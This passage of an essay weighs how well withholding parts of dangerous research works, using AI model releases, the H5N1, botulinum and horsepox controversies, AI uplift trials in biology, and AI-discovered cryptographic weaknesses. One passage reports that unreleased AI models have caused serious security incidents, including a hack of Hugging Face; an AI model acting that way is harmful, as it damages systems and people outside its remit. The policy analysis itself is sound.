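In May 2021, *CogView* (Ding, Yang and colleagues) presented a model with 4 billion weights and much the same structure as DALL-E. It beat DALL-E on a standard measure of image quality. *RenAIssance* (2023) describes CogView as an improvement on DALL-E, while *From paintbrush to pixel* (2023) describes it as concurrent work. The second description seems more accurate. CogView came out four months after OpenAI announced DALL-E, which is very little time to plan, train and write up a model of that size, and the team also had to invent ways to keep the training stable. The project had probably started before the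 announcement, though the announcement may have encouraged the team and OpenAI's paper may have helped with details.

A staged release can also fail without anyone rebuilding the model. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, online and planned to release the weights afterward. The weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

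### AlphaFold 3

The published description of AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts how proteins, DNA, drugs and other molecules fit together, gave others most of what they needed to catch up. Abramson and colleagues at Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published the method in *Nature* in May 2024, with detailed pseudocode but no working code or weights. Other scientists could use the model only through a restricted website, and many protested that they couldn't check the results. DeepMind then promised to release the code within six months, and did so in November, with the weights available to academics on request.

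By then Baidu and the start-up Chai Discovery had already released comparable models. A team at MIT released another, Boltz-1, a few days after DeepMind's code came out, and also allowed companies to use it. All three groups borrowed heavily from the published architecture. The six-month delay therefore did little to slow well-equipped groups, though it inconvenienced scientists who only wanted to use the model.

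The published method also contained a bug. Ligo Biosciences, another start-up that rebuilt AlphaFold 3, found that a formula for weighting errors during training added two quantities where it should have multiplied them. The formula came from earlier work on image generation, so Ligo could compare the two versions and correct it. The mistake is very similar to the wrong sign in the proof-reward formula, and Ligo, a small company, fixed it during ordinary programming.

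### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI disclosed much less about o1, which it previewed in September 2024. It said that reinforcement learning had taught the model to reason at length before answering, and it published graphs showing that o1 did better with more training and more time to think. It did not disclose the training algorithm, the data or how it rewarded the model, and it hid the full reasoning from users.

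DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1 in January 2025 with open weights and a paper explaining how it had trained the model. R1 scored 79.8% on a difficult mathematics competition, and OpenAI's o1 scored 79.2%. DeepSeek's basic method was surprisingly simple. The model tried many problems with checkable answers, and an algorithm rewarded it mainly for getting them right. The paper also described two more complicated methods that had failed, a search through possible next steps and a second model that graded each step. Many outsiders had guessed that o1 used methods like these, and OpenAI's silence about its method had probably led some of them to pursue the wrong approaches.

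OpenAI's proof that a reasoning model was possible seems to have been the biggest help to DeepSeek. OpenAI had shown that long reasoning was worth a large investment and had named the general method, so a capable competitor knew where to look. Parallel work also mattered. DeepSeek had published its reinforcement learning algorithm in February 2024, seven months before o1, and Moonshot AI announced a similar reasoning model on the same day as R1. OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of training on outputs from OpenAI's models, which would be another way to get around a withheld design.

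After DeepSeek published its method, even small groups could use it. Within days, Berkeley researchers spent about $30 to reproduce part of the effect in a small model that played a number game. The largest developers could work from a strong hint, but most others needed the published description.

### Restrictions in 2026

In 2026 the US government began to restrict releases too. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, as Lawfare recounts in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic restored them on 1 July, 19 days later. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A company can withdraw a model this way only if it controls the computers the model runs on, and competitors will still know what the model could do.

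In November Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, along with a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). The small effect is unsurprising, because Anthropic is continuing smaller research projects and other companies haven't stopped.

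*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. It reports that many employees no longer believe the most powerful internal models can be released safely. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models altogether. Another suggestion is to keep the models for internal use and let outsiders benefit through specialised products.

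Keeping a model internal protects the public from people who would misuse it, but not necessarily from the model itself. Unreleased models have already caused serious security incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills. Competitors can also learn about unreleased models from company announcements. Anthropic has announced that an unreleased version of Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, so competitors know that such a model is possible.

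### How far open models trail

Developers of open-weight models have stayed close behind the leaders. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models, which include most of the strongest open ones, had trailed American models by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap among released models was still only months in 2026, when the open-weight Kimi K3 ranked fourth on the independent index mentioned earlier.

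These estimates compare only publicly available models. Anthropic and OpenAI have much stronger models that they haven't released, so the estimates understate how far open models are behind the frontier. If the companies release less, the measured gap could shrink while the actual gap grows.

The lag is also a poor measure of what secrecy achieves. Open developers may be behind because they have less compute, don't know the leaders' methods, or start later. Kimi K3 used published designs, such as DeltaNet and Muon, and still needed a very large training run.

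### Withholding a model and withholding a design

Withholding a model mainly stops people who can't afford to train their own, while withholding a design stops people who have the money but don't know how. OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-3 kept the model from spammers and hobbyists for about two years but barely slowed DeepMind, which had read the paper. A developer worried about misuse by small groups therefore has good reason to keep the weights private even after publishing the design, though doing so does much less to prevent a race between large companies.

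A withheld model becomes easier to copy as compute gets cheaper, and its developer can roughly predict when a given group will be able to afford to copy it. But keeping a design secret can lose all its value in a day if somebody else has the same idea or an employee leaks it.

A company that keeps a model on its own computers also has finer control over its use. Shevlane compares this to lending out a tool instead of handing over information. The company can watch how customers use the model, forbid some uses and change its mind later. Removing a piece before publication is much cruder. Microsoft once released a chatbot without the small amount of code needed to produce replies, because it worried about offensive answers. Other programmers had already written substitutes, so the omission stopped only people who didn't look for one and left everyone else able to use the whole chatbot.

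Someone with a flawed design usually has no working model to offer through an online interface, so they can choose only which parts of the description and which results to share, and when. But their publication also lacks proof that the method works, which seems to be what most helped the strongest competitors in the cases of GPT-3 and o1.

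## What biology shows about partial publication

Biologists have more experience than AI researchers of withholding part of a result when they publish, because some of their results could help people make weapons. Readers of a biology paper without its methods, much like readers of an incomplete AI design, have to work out the missing part themselves.

### The bird flu papers

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but by 2012 it had killed about 60% of those known to have caught it. In 2011 two research teams submitted papers on altered H5N1 viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam led one team, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin led the other. Until then nobody had known whether H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals. Fouchier called his virus "probably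 one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*.

The US government asked an independent committee, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), to review both papers. In December 2011 the board advised the journals, *Science* and *Nature*, to publish the general conclusions without the methods or the specific mutations. Its members wanted governments to know that a pandemic was possible, without revealing how to cause one. In a statement included in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), they described their advice as unanimous and as unprecedented in the life sciences. The board had no legal power over publication (Epstein, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, 2025).

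Fouchier, his colleague Ab Osterhaus, the security scholar John Steinbruner and several other experts debated the advice in *The fight over flu* (2012), a set of short comments in *Nature*. D. A. Henderson, who had led the campaign to eradicate smallpox, didn't want anyone to publish a "blueprint" for such a virus. Kwok-Yung Yuen, a microbiologist in Hong Kong, accepted that censorship wouldn't stop a determined country or individual but thought it would allow time to stockpile drugs and vaccines. He suggested giving the mutations confidentially to the heads of flu surveillance laboratories, who could look for them in wild viruses.

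Fouchier and Osterhaus objected that one country was dominating a decision that affected everyone, including the countries where people were dying of H5N1. In another objection, published by the science writer Carl Zimmer, the virologist Vincent Racaniello argued that unknown scientists with a fresh view often do the best experiments. A list of approved readers would probably leave those scientists out.

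Lynn Klotz and Ed Sylvester worried more about accidents than about terrorists. They assumed that each laboratory working on a dangerous virus has a 1% chance of letting it escape each year, so the chance of at least one escape from 42 laboratories in a given year is 34%. If a paper led ten more laboratories to start similar work, that chance would rise to 41% under the same assumption.

### Why the journals didn't remove the details

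Redaction would work only if the people who needed the missing details could still get them, and there was no system for that. Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* reported that the editors of both journals put off their decision until the government explained how genuine researchers would get the information. Steinbruner wanted an international body to vet readers, show them the papers only on a screen and record who had seen them. He admitted that this would take some time to set up, because every country would have to agree.

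In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) invited 22 people to Geneva to read the full and redacted versions. They decided redaction wasn't viable because nobody could quickly build a system for sharing the details with laboratories around the world while keeping them secret. Some participants also pointed out that knowledgeable scientists could easily work out what was missing, because neither team had used new methods. TIME's *Should Journals Describe How Scientists Made a Killer Flu?* had already suggested that the conclusions alone might be enough for a dedicated reader.

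Export control laws were also among the reasons the researchers had to publish either all of their methods and results or none of them, according to *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research* (Casadevall, Enquist, Imperiale and colleagues, 2013).

The board met again in March to consider revised versions of the papers. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the members unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's paper after some clarifications. The majority now thought the papers would not help anyone do harm soon, because the mutations didn't seem to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also expected the details to help surveillance, and feared withholding them would damage cooperation with other countries.

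The minority thought Fouchier's mutations did produce such a virus. They also doubted the details would help much in the near term, since wild viruses might evolve differently and existing surveillance was too slow to catch a fast-spreading strain. Both papers came out in full in May and June, according to *WHO offers some guidance on risky H5N1 studies*, from the infectious disease news service CIDRAP.

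### The papers as incomplete designs

The redacted papers would have been incomplete designs, but readers would have known that complete versions existed and could have guessed which standard techniques to try. For specialists, r, the chance of repair in the earlier model, would therefore have been high. Redaction would have protected best against people who could follow a full method but couldn't reconstruct one, so its value depended heavily on how many such people there were. The WHO's report gives no estimate of that number.

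By March most of the board thought the papers were incomplete even without redactions, because the viruses they described lacked one of the two dangerous properties. The majority approved publication partly for that reason, and asked Fouchier not to add anything that would supply the missing property. But a third of the members read the same manuscript, questioned the same author, and thought nothing was missing. If experts can disagree this much about a virus that already exists, an author's opinion that an AI design "isn't finished" should carry little weight on its own.

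The majority also focused mainly on what readers could do in the near term. Shevlane and Dafoe would have asked what later research was likely to add, and the board expected other laboratories to consider similar experiments. By the end of 2013, at least two more papers had described altered bird flu viruses with new abilities.

American policy has since moved the decision earlier. From 2013 the US health department reviewed certain H5N1 experiments before paying for them, and one of its conditions was that researchers expected to share the results widely. Officials could refuse to fund an experiment if they would want its results kept secret. An AI researcher with an incomplete design can make a similar choice before running the experiment that would complete it, while there are no results to leak.

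### The botulinum toxin that wasn't new

In October 2013 researchers at the California Department of Public Health reported what seemed to be the first new type of botulinum toxin in over 40 years. It came from bacteria that had infected a baby, and it appeared to resist the available antitoxins. Because botulinum toxin is one of the most poisonous substances known, the researchers withheld the genetic sequence that others would need to make it.

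The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* waived its usual rules and published the papers without the sequence, which it planned to add once somebody had developed an antitoxin. Its deputy editor told the journalist Helen Branswell that the finding was important enough to share with other scientists. Fouchier thought the researchers could have waited for the antitoxin before publishing anything, and asked, "Why rush now?" Casadevall and colleagues praised the journal's decision but asked who would have access to the sequence and how anyone would confirm the finding. The California team had consulted several federal agencies, but in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, Korch (2014) disputed that officials had recommended withholding the sequence.

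The claim that made the toxin seem so dangerous turned out to be wrong. Researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the University of Wisconsin found that the toxin was a hybrid of two known types, and that an antitoxin already in the national stockpile neutralised it. The CDC researcher who led the work told CIDRAP that the California team might have tested it against an older, weaker antitoxin, but said this was a guess.

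An expert could see problems even in the redacted version. Johnson (2014), in *Validity of Botulinum Neurotoxin Serotype H*, pointed out that combinations of existing antitoxins had protected mice in the original study, which suggested a hybrid. But confirming this required the bacteria, which the CDC waited two years to receive, according to Connecticut Public's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014). Until then, nobody outside the California laboratory could check the claim or work on a defence in case it was true. The team had kept the sequence secret because there seemed to be no antitoxin, but the secrecy made it harder to discover that an antitoxin existed.

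Most of the delay probably came from the slow sharing of the bacteria rather than from the gap in the published papers. Paul Keim, a former chair of the NSABB and one of Casadevall's co-authors, still thought in 2015 that the journal had been right to keep the sequence from the public. But he thought other laboratories should have received the bacteria sooner, and the sequence in confidence. Instead, researchers had to work out the sequence again. Keim suggested that secrecy could have an expiry date, or that a neutral third party could hold such data so that scientists couldn't use security as an excuse to shut out competitors.

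An AI researcher who hides a design because it looks dangerous could make the same kind of mistake. If the design does not work, safety researchers who hear about it might spend months preparing for a system that nobody can build. A confidential test by one independent group would prevent most of that waste.

### Horsepox and the "obvious" result

In January 2018 three scientists described how they had built horsepox, a virus that nobody had detected in the wild for decades, from synthetic DNA. Horsepox isn't a significant disease in people, but it is closely related to smallpox. In *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, two of the scientists, Noyce and Evans (2018), acknowledged that any method for assembling horsepox could also be used to make the smallpox virus, and that locking up the last known smallpox stocks was therefore no longer enough.

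David Evans argued that experts had learned little from the horsepox paper. He said many other scientists could have done the same work and "don't need blueprints" (CIDRAP's *Step-by-step horsepox study stokes dual-use controversy*). The paper's academic editor, Thiel (2018), in *Synthetic viruses*, also saw no major change in the chance that smallpox would return. But Gregory Koblentz, a biosecurity scholar, wrote in Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* (2018) that the work crossed a red line. Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, thought publishing the process lowered the technical hurdles to making smallpox and that the benefits didn't justify this. Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether it was a case of the unilateralist's curse.

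A result can be obvious to experts and still be hazardous if it helps people in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone. Evans may well have been right that any good poxvirus laboratory could have built the virus, but a competent scientist from a neighbouring field might have given up halfway without a published account of which route worked. How much the paper added to the danger depends on how many people were in that position, and neither side seems to have counted them.

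Noyce and Evans also presented their work as a warning that synthetic biology could probably produce any virus. This seems to conflict with the claim that everybody already knew that. Both could be true if experts knew and governments didn't, but governments needed to know only that somebody had built the virus, not the step-by-step method, which was useful mainly to people who wanted to build one.

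### Does a written method go far enough?

Many people doubt that a published method would let a beginner make a biological weapon, because laboratory work takes a lot of tacit knowledge. Past weapons programmes give this view some support, but they don't show how much of the difficulty was tacit. When the Soviet Union moved anthrax production to a new plant in Kazakhstan in the 1980s, it transferred experienced staff as well as documents. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but its attempts to use botulinum toxin and anthrax caused no confirmed deaths. However, Aum apparently used a harmless vaccine strain of anthrax, a mistake that better documentation might have prevented.

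*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that biosecurity experts rely too much on beginners' inexperience to prevent misuse, since the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills. AI might also supply some of what written methods leave out. METR (2026) reports that by early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

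In the summer of 2025 the nonprofit Active Site tested whether such models helped beginners in a real laboratory. It gave 153 people with little experience eight weeks to attempt several tasks, using harmless materials. Half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the best AI models of the time. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that 5% of those with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with 7% of those without. So few people succeeded that one or two different outcomes could have changed the result. Active Site estimated that AI multiplied an average beginner's success by between 0.69 and 2.4, so a very large effect is unlikely but a useful one is possible. People with AI did better on 16 of the 17 smaller steps.

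*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined one of the core tasks using participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. The original analysis counted 56 people with AI as having planned the task correctly. Only 12 of them (21%) completed it, which suggested that most lacked practical skill. But the notebooks showed that only 29 had used a plan that could work, so the success rate in the lab may have been as high as 41%. The models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

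Many of these beginners were in effect working from a flawed design. They had good equipment and weeks to experiment, but most of them never found the flaw. When readers are this inexperienced, publishing a flawed design can be almost as safe as keeping it secret, at least until they can ask a better model to fix it.

AI already helps much more with work done entirely on a computer than with laboratory work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that beginners with AI did better than beginners with only the internet, and sometimes better than experts. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes a similar gap among working scientists. There seem to be no comparable laboratory trials with experienced biologists, who are better able to notice bad advice and far more likely to know how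 to complete an incomplete method.

### Access for vetted readers

In 2025 Microsoft researchers and colleagues tried the arrangement that had been missing in 2012, when they published a paper in *Science* about the screening software that DNA synthesis companies use to spot dangerous orders. They had found that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that this software failed to recognise them. Before publishing, they worked with the software's developers to fix most of the weakness. The paper describes the problem and the fix to everybody, but only applicants who pass a check can get the sensitive data and code.

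A separate nonprofit organisation, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, reviews the applications, so the authors can't shut out their rivals themselves. The restricted material is divided into tiers by how dangerous it is. This arrangement is close to what Keim had proposed, and it shows that a leading journal will accept a paper on such terms. It is too early to know whether approved readers will keep the material secret. The arrangement also suits this paper unusually well, because the developers who most needed the details were few and easy to identify.

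### How AI designs differ

Someone who has made a dangerous virus needs no further investment to cause harm, and the virus can spread by itself, so biologists have to worry about even a single hostile reader with a modest laboratory. An AI design has no effect until somebody uses it to train a model. If training takes thousands of processors, governments could watch or restrict the few developers who have them. A typical AI design is therefore safer to publish than a typical method for making a virus, but this doesn't hold for designs like the Tiny Recursive Model, which a single researcher could build cheaply.

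Readers of AI designs are also harder to vet. A biologist can tell flu surveillance laboratories from terrorists with some confidence by checking who they are and why they want the data. But the reader most able to build a dangerous AI system may be a respected company with lawful plans, which would pass any such check. Vetting would have to cover how carefully a company develops its systems, which is much harder to verify than its identity.

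Restricting access to AI designs would also exclude far more legitimate users than it does in biology. Few laboratories can use the mutations that let bird flu spread, whereas a better training method could help thousands of developers make ordinary products such as medical software and translation tools. There may also never be a good time to lift the restriction. The botulinum researchers could plan to release their sequence once an antitoxin was ready, but nobody knows what the equivalent would be for a design that makes AI systems generally more capable.

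The reassuring results from the laboratory trial probably don't apply to AI designs. Beginners in the trial had to keep cells alive and handle tiny amounts of liquid, and AI models could only advise them. AI agents can run the experiments on an AI design themselves, so if testing the design takes few resources, a missing step gives much weaker protection than it does in biology.

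## What cryptography shows about flawed and withheld results

Cryptographers, who design and break secret codes, are closer to AI researchers than biologists are in that their readers can often check or complete a published idea with a computer or pencil and paper. Leaving out a step therefore protects people only if the step is hard to work out. Academic cryptographers publish nearly everything, including work that turns out to be wrong. In December 2026, however, two AI companies announced that they had found weaknesses in codes that protect the internet and would not reveal how.

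### Why cryptographers publish their designs

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs listed requirements for military ciphers, which are methods of scrambling messages. The best-known requirement, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows exactly how it works. Only the key, today usually a long random number, has to be secret. Users can replace a stolen key in seconds, but replacing the cipher in every radio or phone may take years.

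The principle doesn't require anyone to publish a cipher. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the government's messages and reads other people's, kept its cipher Skipjack classified until 1998. Academics publish ciphers mainly so that others can find the mistakes. Almost anyone can invent a cipher that they can't break themselves, so a designer's confidence is weak evidence that the cipher is secure. Other cryptographers begin to trust a design once many skilled people have tried to break it and failed.

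NIST, the US standards agency, turned this habit into a procedure. In 1998 it announced 15 candidates for a new standard cipher and invited everyone, including the rival designers, to attack them. It picked the winner, now called AES, two years later.

Some secret ciphers have turned out to be weak. Police forces in many countries used radios whose ciphers a European standards body had kept secret since the 1990s. The Dutch security firm Midnight Blue extracted the ciphers from a radio and published its findings in 2023. One cipher was supposed to have an 80-bit key but effectively used only 32 bits, which leaves about four billion possible keys, few enough for an ordinary computer to try them all. Secrecy had kept this flaw from researchers who would have reported it for more than 20 years, and it is unclear whether spies had already found it.

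### The NSA and the universities

In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University described public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met agree on a secret key while others listen. Until then governments had done most of the serious research on codes. The NSA worried that foreign governments would adopt better ciphers, and that published attacks would alert them to weaknesses in their existing ones.

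In July 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned the engineers' association IEEE that discussing cryptography research at an international conference could break arms export law. Hellman presented his students' papers himself that autumn, because Stanford could defend a professor in court more easily than a student. In 1978 the Justice Department's lawyers advised that using the export rules to stop academics from publishing their ideas would be unconstitutional.

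Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, then looked for an agreement. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended voluntary review. Authors could send papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes but not impose them, and it asked for few. The arrangement relied on everyone's cooperation, though. After the NSA objected to a paper on fast encryption by Ralph Merkle, a Xerox employee, Xerox agreed not to publish it, but a copy reached the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online in 1989.

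Some secrets from this period lasted much longer than others. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, found a practical method of public-key encryption in 1973. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT independently found essentially the same method less than four years later. But when IBM researchers discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful general way to attack ciphers, in 1974, they kept it secret after talking to the NSA. It stayed unpublished until Eli Biham and Shamir published it in 1990.

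IBM had used its discovery to strengthen DES, the US standard cipher of the time. Anyone could read the full design of DES, but not the reasons for some of its features. Academics studied those features for about 15 years before publicly identifying the attack that the features were meant to resist. Something important can therefore stay hidden for a long time after a partial disclosure, at least if readers don't know what to look for.

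### A broken key exchange that became a tool

Large quantum computers could solve the mathematical problems behind older public-key methods, so researchers have spent years looking for "post-quantum" replacements. In 2011 David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed one called SIDH. A scheme based on SIDH had unusually small keys, and in early July 2022 NIST kept the scheme in its contest for new standards. Less than four weeks later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven published a way to break it. Their program recovered a key at the lowest proposed security level in about an hour on a single processor core.

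SIDH had been public for 11 years when it was broken, so open criticism can miss a fatal flaw for a long time. The attack relied on a 1997 theorem from an area of pure mathematics that few cryptographers followed. Still, critics found the flaw before NIST had recommended the scheme for general use.

The weakness came from extra information that users had to publish to make the exchange work. The underlying mathematical problem still seems hard, so SIDH is closer to a buggy design than a wrong one. Other researchers soon proposed repairs that hid part of the extra information, but these needed much larger keys, and small keys had been SIDH's main attraction.

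The attack was more useful than the repairs. It gave mathematicians an efficient way to reconstruct a certain kind of hidden map between curves, and designers realised that honest users could use it too. Within a year, researchers had used the technique to build a new encryption scheme and a much faster way of signing documents with SQIsign, another post-quantum scheme.

A critic who works out why a design fails may discover a component more valuable than the design itself. This was a good outcome in cryptography, but people who favour withholding AI designs would worry about it.

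### An error in the ninth step

Many post-quantum schemes depend on a problem called learning with errors (LWE). Suppose you have a list of equations such as 3x + 5y = 7, in arithmetic that wraps round like the hours on a clock. With enough exact equations, school algebra gives x and y. In LWE, the number on the right of each equation is off by a small random amount, and nobody has published an efficient way to find the unknowns when there are hundreds of them. A fast quantum method for LWE would also solve hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

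Yilei Chen (2024), in *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems*, described such a method for some versions of LWE. A nine-step quantum procedure was supposed to produce one exact equation about the unknowns per run, and enough runs would give a set of equations that algebra could solve. Chen pointed out that the method couldn't break the schemes NIST was considering. The method needed the number at which the arithmetic wraps round to be at least roughly the square of the number of unknowns. With 768 unknowns, that is about 590,000, but the leading candidate used 3,329.

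Chen posted the paper on 10 April 2024. Eight days later, according to *Beyond LWE* (2026), Chen reported that Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick had independently found a bug in the ninth step. Chen didn't know how to fix it and withdrew the main claim, but left the paper online as a source of techniques.

*Exact Coset Sampling for Quantum Lattice Algorithms* (Zhang, 2025) proposed a new ninth step that would recover the secret in the cases Chen had considered. The step works only under several conditions, one of which is that it receives a piece of information about each run. Until somebody shows that Chen's earlier steps can meet those conditions, the algorithm remains an incomplete design. It could still be completed, since DeltaNet went more than three years without a fast training method before it got one.

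Other readers have settled a similar claim more conclusively. In 2026 Daniel Simon announced a fast quantum algorithm for a problem closely related to lattices. By 15 August, according to *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026), Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry had proved that the algorithm could not work, even if Simon's proof were corrected, because it discards information it needs.

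Cryptographers can sometimes give a verdict as clear as that one because an algorithm of this kind comes with a mathematical argument that others can check line by line. Most AI designs come with experimental results instead, which rarely settle questions about a flawed design.

### Thirteen days

Chen's readers had the whole argument in front of them. In 2008 outsiders worked out a serious software flaw from much less.

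Early that year the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the domain name system (DNS), which converts website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. The flaw affected software from many makers, and an attacker could use it to send people to a fake copy of their bank's website. Kaminsky told a small group of engineers, who spent months preparing fixes in secret. The makers released the fixes together on 8 July. Kaminsky announced that the flaw existed but asked other researchers not to speculate about it publicly until he explained it at a conference on 6 August, so that companies would have about four weeks to install the fixes.

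They had 13 days before the details came out. On 21 July the researcher Thomas Dullien, better known as Halvar Flake, posted a guess about the flaw on his blog, though he wasn't a DNS specialist. A security company that Kaminsky had briefed then accidentally published a full explanation. It quickly took the post down, but others had already copied it, and programs for exploiting the flaw appeared within days.

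The secret had survived for months while outsiders didn't know there was anything to find. They then learned from the announcement that a serious flaw existed and which system it was in, and from the fixes which behaviour the engineers wanted to change. The 13 days still helped companies that installed the fixes promptly. But an AI researcher who announces a design as "too dangerous to publish", and names the problem it solves, should expect it to stay secret for much less time than if they had said nothing.

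### Anthropic's lattice papers

By the summer of 2026, AI models were finding new attacks on ciphers, and at first Anthropic published them. *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (Green, 2026) discusses two from late July. One was against HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme, and the other was an improved attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES. Researchers often study weakened versions to measure a cipher's safety margin.

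Anthropic was more careful with its next results, which concerned lattices. NIST's main post-quantum standards use lattices with a repeating algebraic structure because the structure makes the schemes faster and more compact. Unreleased Claude models had found a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure.

The algorithm's running time is quasi-polynomial, meaning it grows much more slowly than an exponential as the problem gets larger. In the simplest case, a quasi-polynomial method takes n^(log₂ n) steps for a problem of size n. If n is 1,024, that is 2^100 steps, compared with 2^1,024 for a method that takes 2^n. But the advantage appears only at enormous sizes. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, notes that the corresponding measure is fixed at 256, 512 or 1,024 in the standards, and the new algorithm has other computational requirements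 that grow quickly.

On 16 November, Anthropic sent drafts to the US government and to independent cryptographers, some of whom belonged to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 experts. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), CIRG estimated that attacking even the smallest versions of the standards this way would take far more than 2^1,000 quantum operations. Older attacks need vastly fewer operations, and even those are far beyond anyone's reach.

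Word of the results got out before the review ended. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, describes a weekend of rumours that an AI company could break widely used encryption. During this period Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive, posted a cryptographic hash of the paper's title so that he could later prove he had known it. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, recounts that Michael DeBono then used two AI models, Gemini and Fable, to recover the title, basically by guessing every plausible wording.

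Nobody can reverse a hash, but anyone can hash a guess and check whether it matches. A paper's title is short, and experts use a limited vocabulary, so a language model can produce good guesses. The hash of a whole paper is safe from this because nobody will guess every character. A title would also have been safe if Hoskinson had added a long, secret random string before hashing it. With 128 random bits, even someone who guessed the title would have about 3.4 × 10^38 strings to try.

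The title revealed the type of lattice, the need for a quantum computer and the approximate speed of the attack. Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist, thought most cryptographers would find it self-explanatory. It didn't reveal the method, and there is no sign that anyone reconstructed that before Anthropic published the papers on 30 November. Aaronson wondered why Anthropic hadn't simply released the paper when the rumours began, since it posed no immediate threat. But the two weeks of expert review had some value, because the assessment came out on the same day as the papers and could contradict the worst rumours.

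The published attack resembles an incomplete design because it can't be used against real systems unless someone improves it. CIRG thinks it reasonable to expect improvements soon, but does not know whether they will threaten the standards. People have already begun to identify publicly which improvement matters. In *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, Tsai (2026) quotes a later addition to Aaronson's post, according to which the practical effect may depend strongly on whether anyone can reduce one of the attack's remaining resource requirements.

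Publishing was still reasonable, because defenders can start moving to alternatives before an attacker has a practical method or a large enough quantum computer. Anthropic found no better attack on lattices without the special structure, and some of its other results strengthened the case for those lattices. NIST has also chosen a backup standard based on different mathematics.

Anthropic's algorithm does not repair Chen's. Chen claimed to solve LWE without special structure, whereas the new attack depends on it. CIRG's assessment doesn't mention Chen, and it is unclear whether the Claude models borrowed any of Chen's techniques.

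### The findings that the companies kept

There were other discoveries besides the lattice results. On 2 December the NSA and US technology companies announced that one or more important cryptographic protocols were weaker than previously believed. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had been testing unreleased models and reported the findings to the government.

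The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They were also strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping people develop such attacks.

Two companies found weaknesses, apparently without learning of them from each other, which suggests that a third could do the same. But both had some of the strongest models in the world, so this is weaker evidence about a group a year behind. The companies withheld the dates of their discoveries, which are some of the best evidence of how long their secrecy might work. If the discoveries came a week apart, the secret may not last long, while a gap of six months would suggest that the weaknesses were harder to find.

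The announcement itself helped other groups somewhat, because they now know that AI can find weaknesses in systems people currently use and that the search is worth funding. The official advice to change systems also gives them a rough idea of where to look, much as the DNS fixes did. The companies could hardly avoid giving this help, because they had to give people a reason to change.

### Why withhold the methods?

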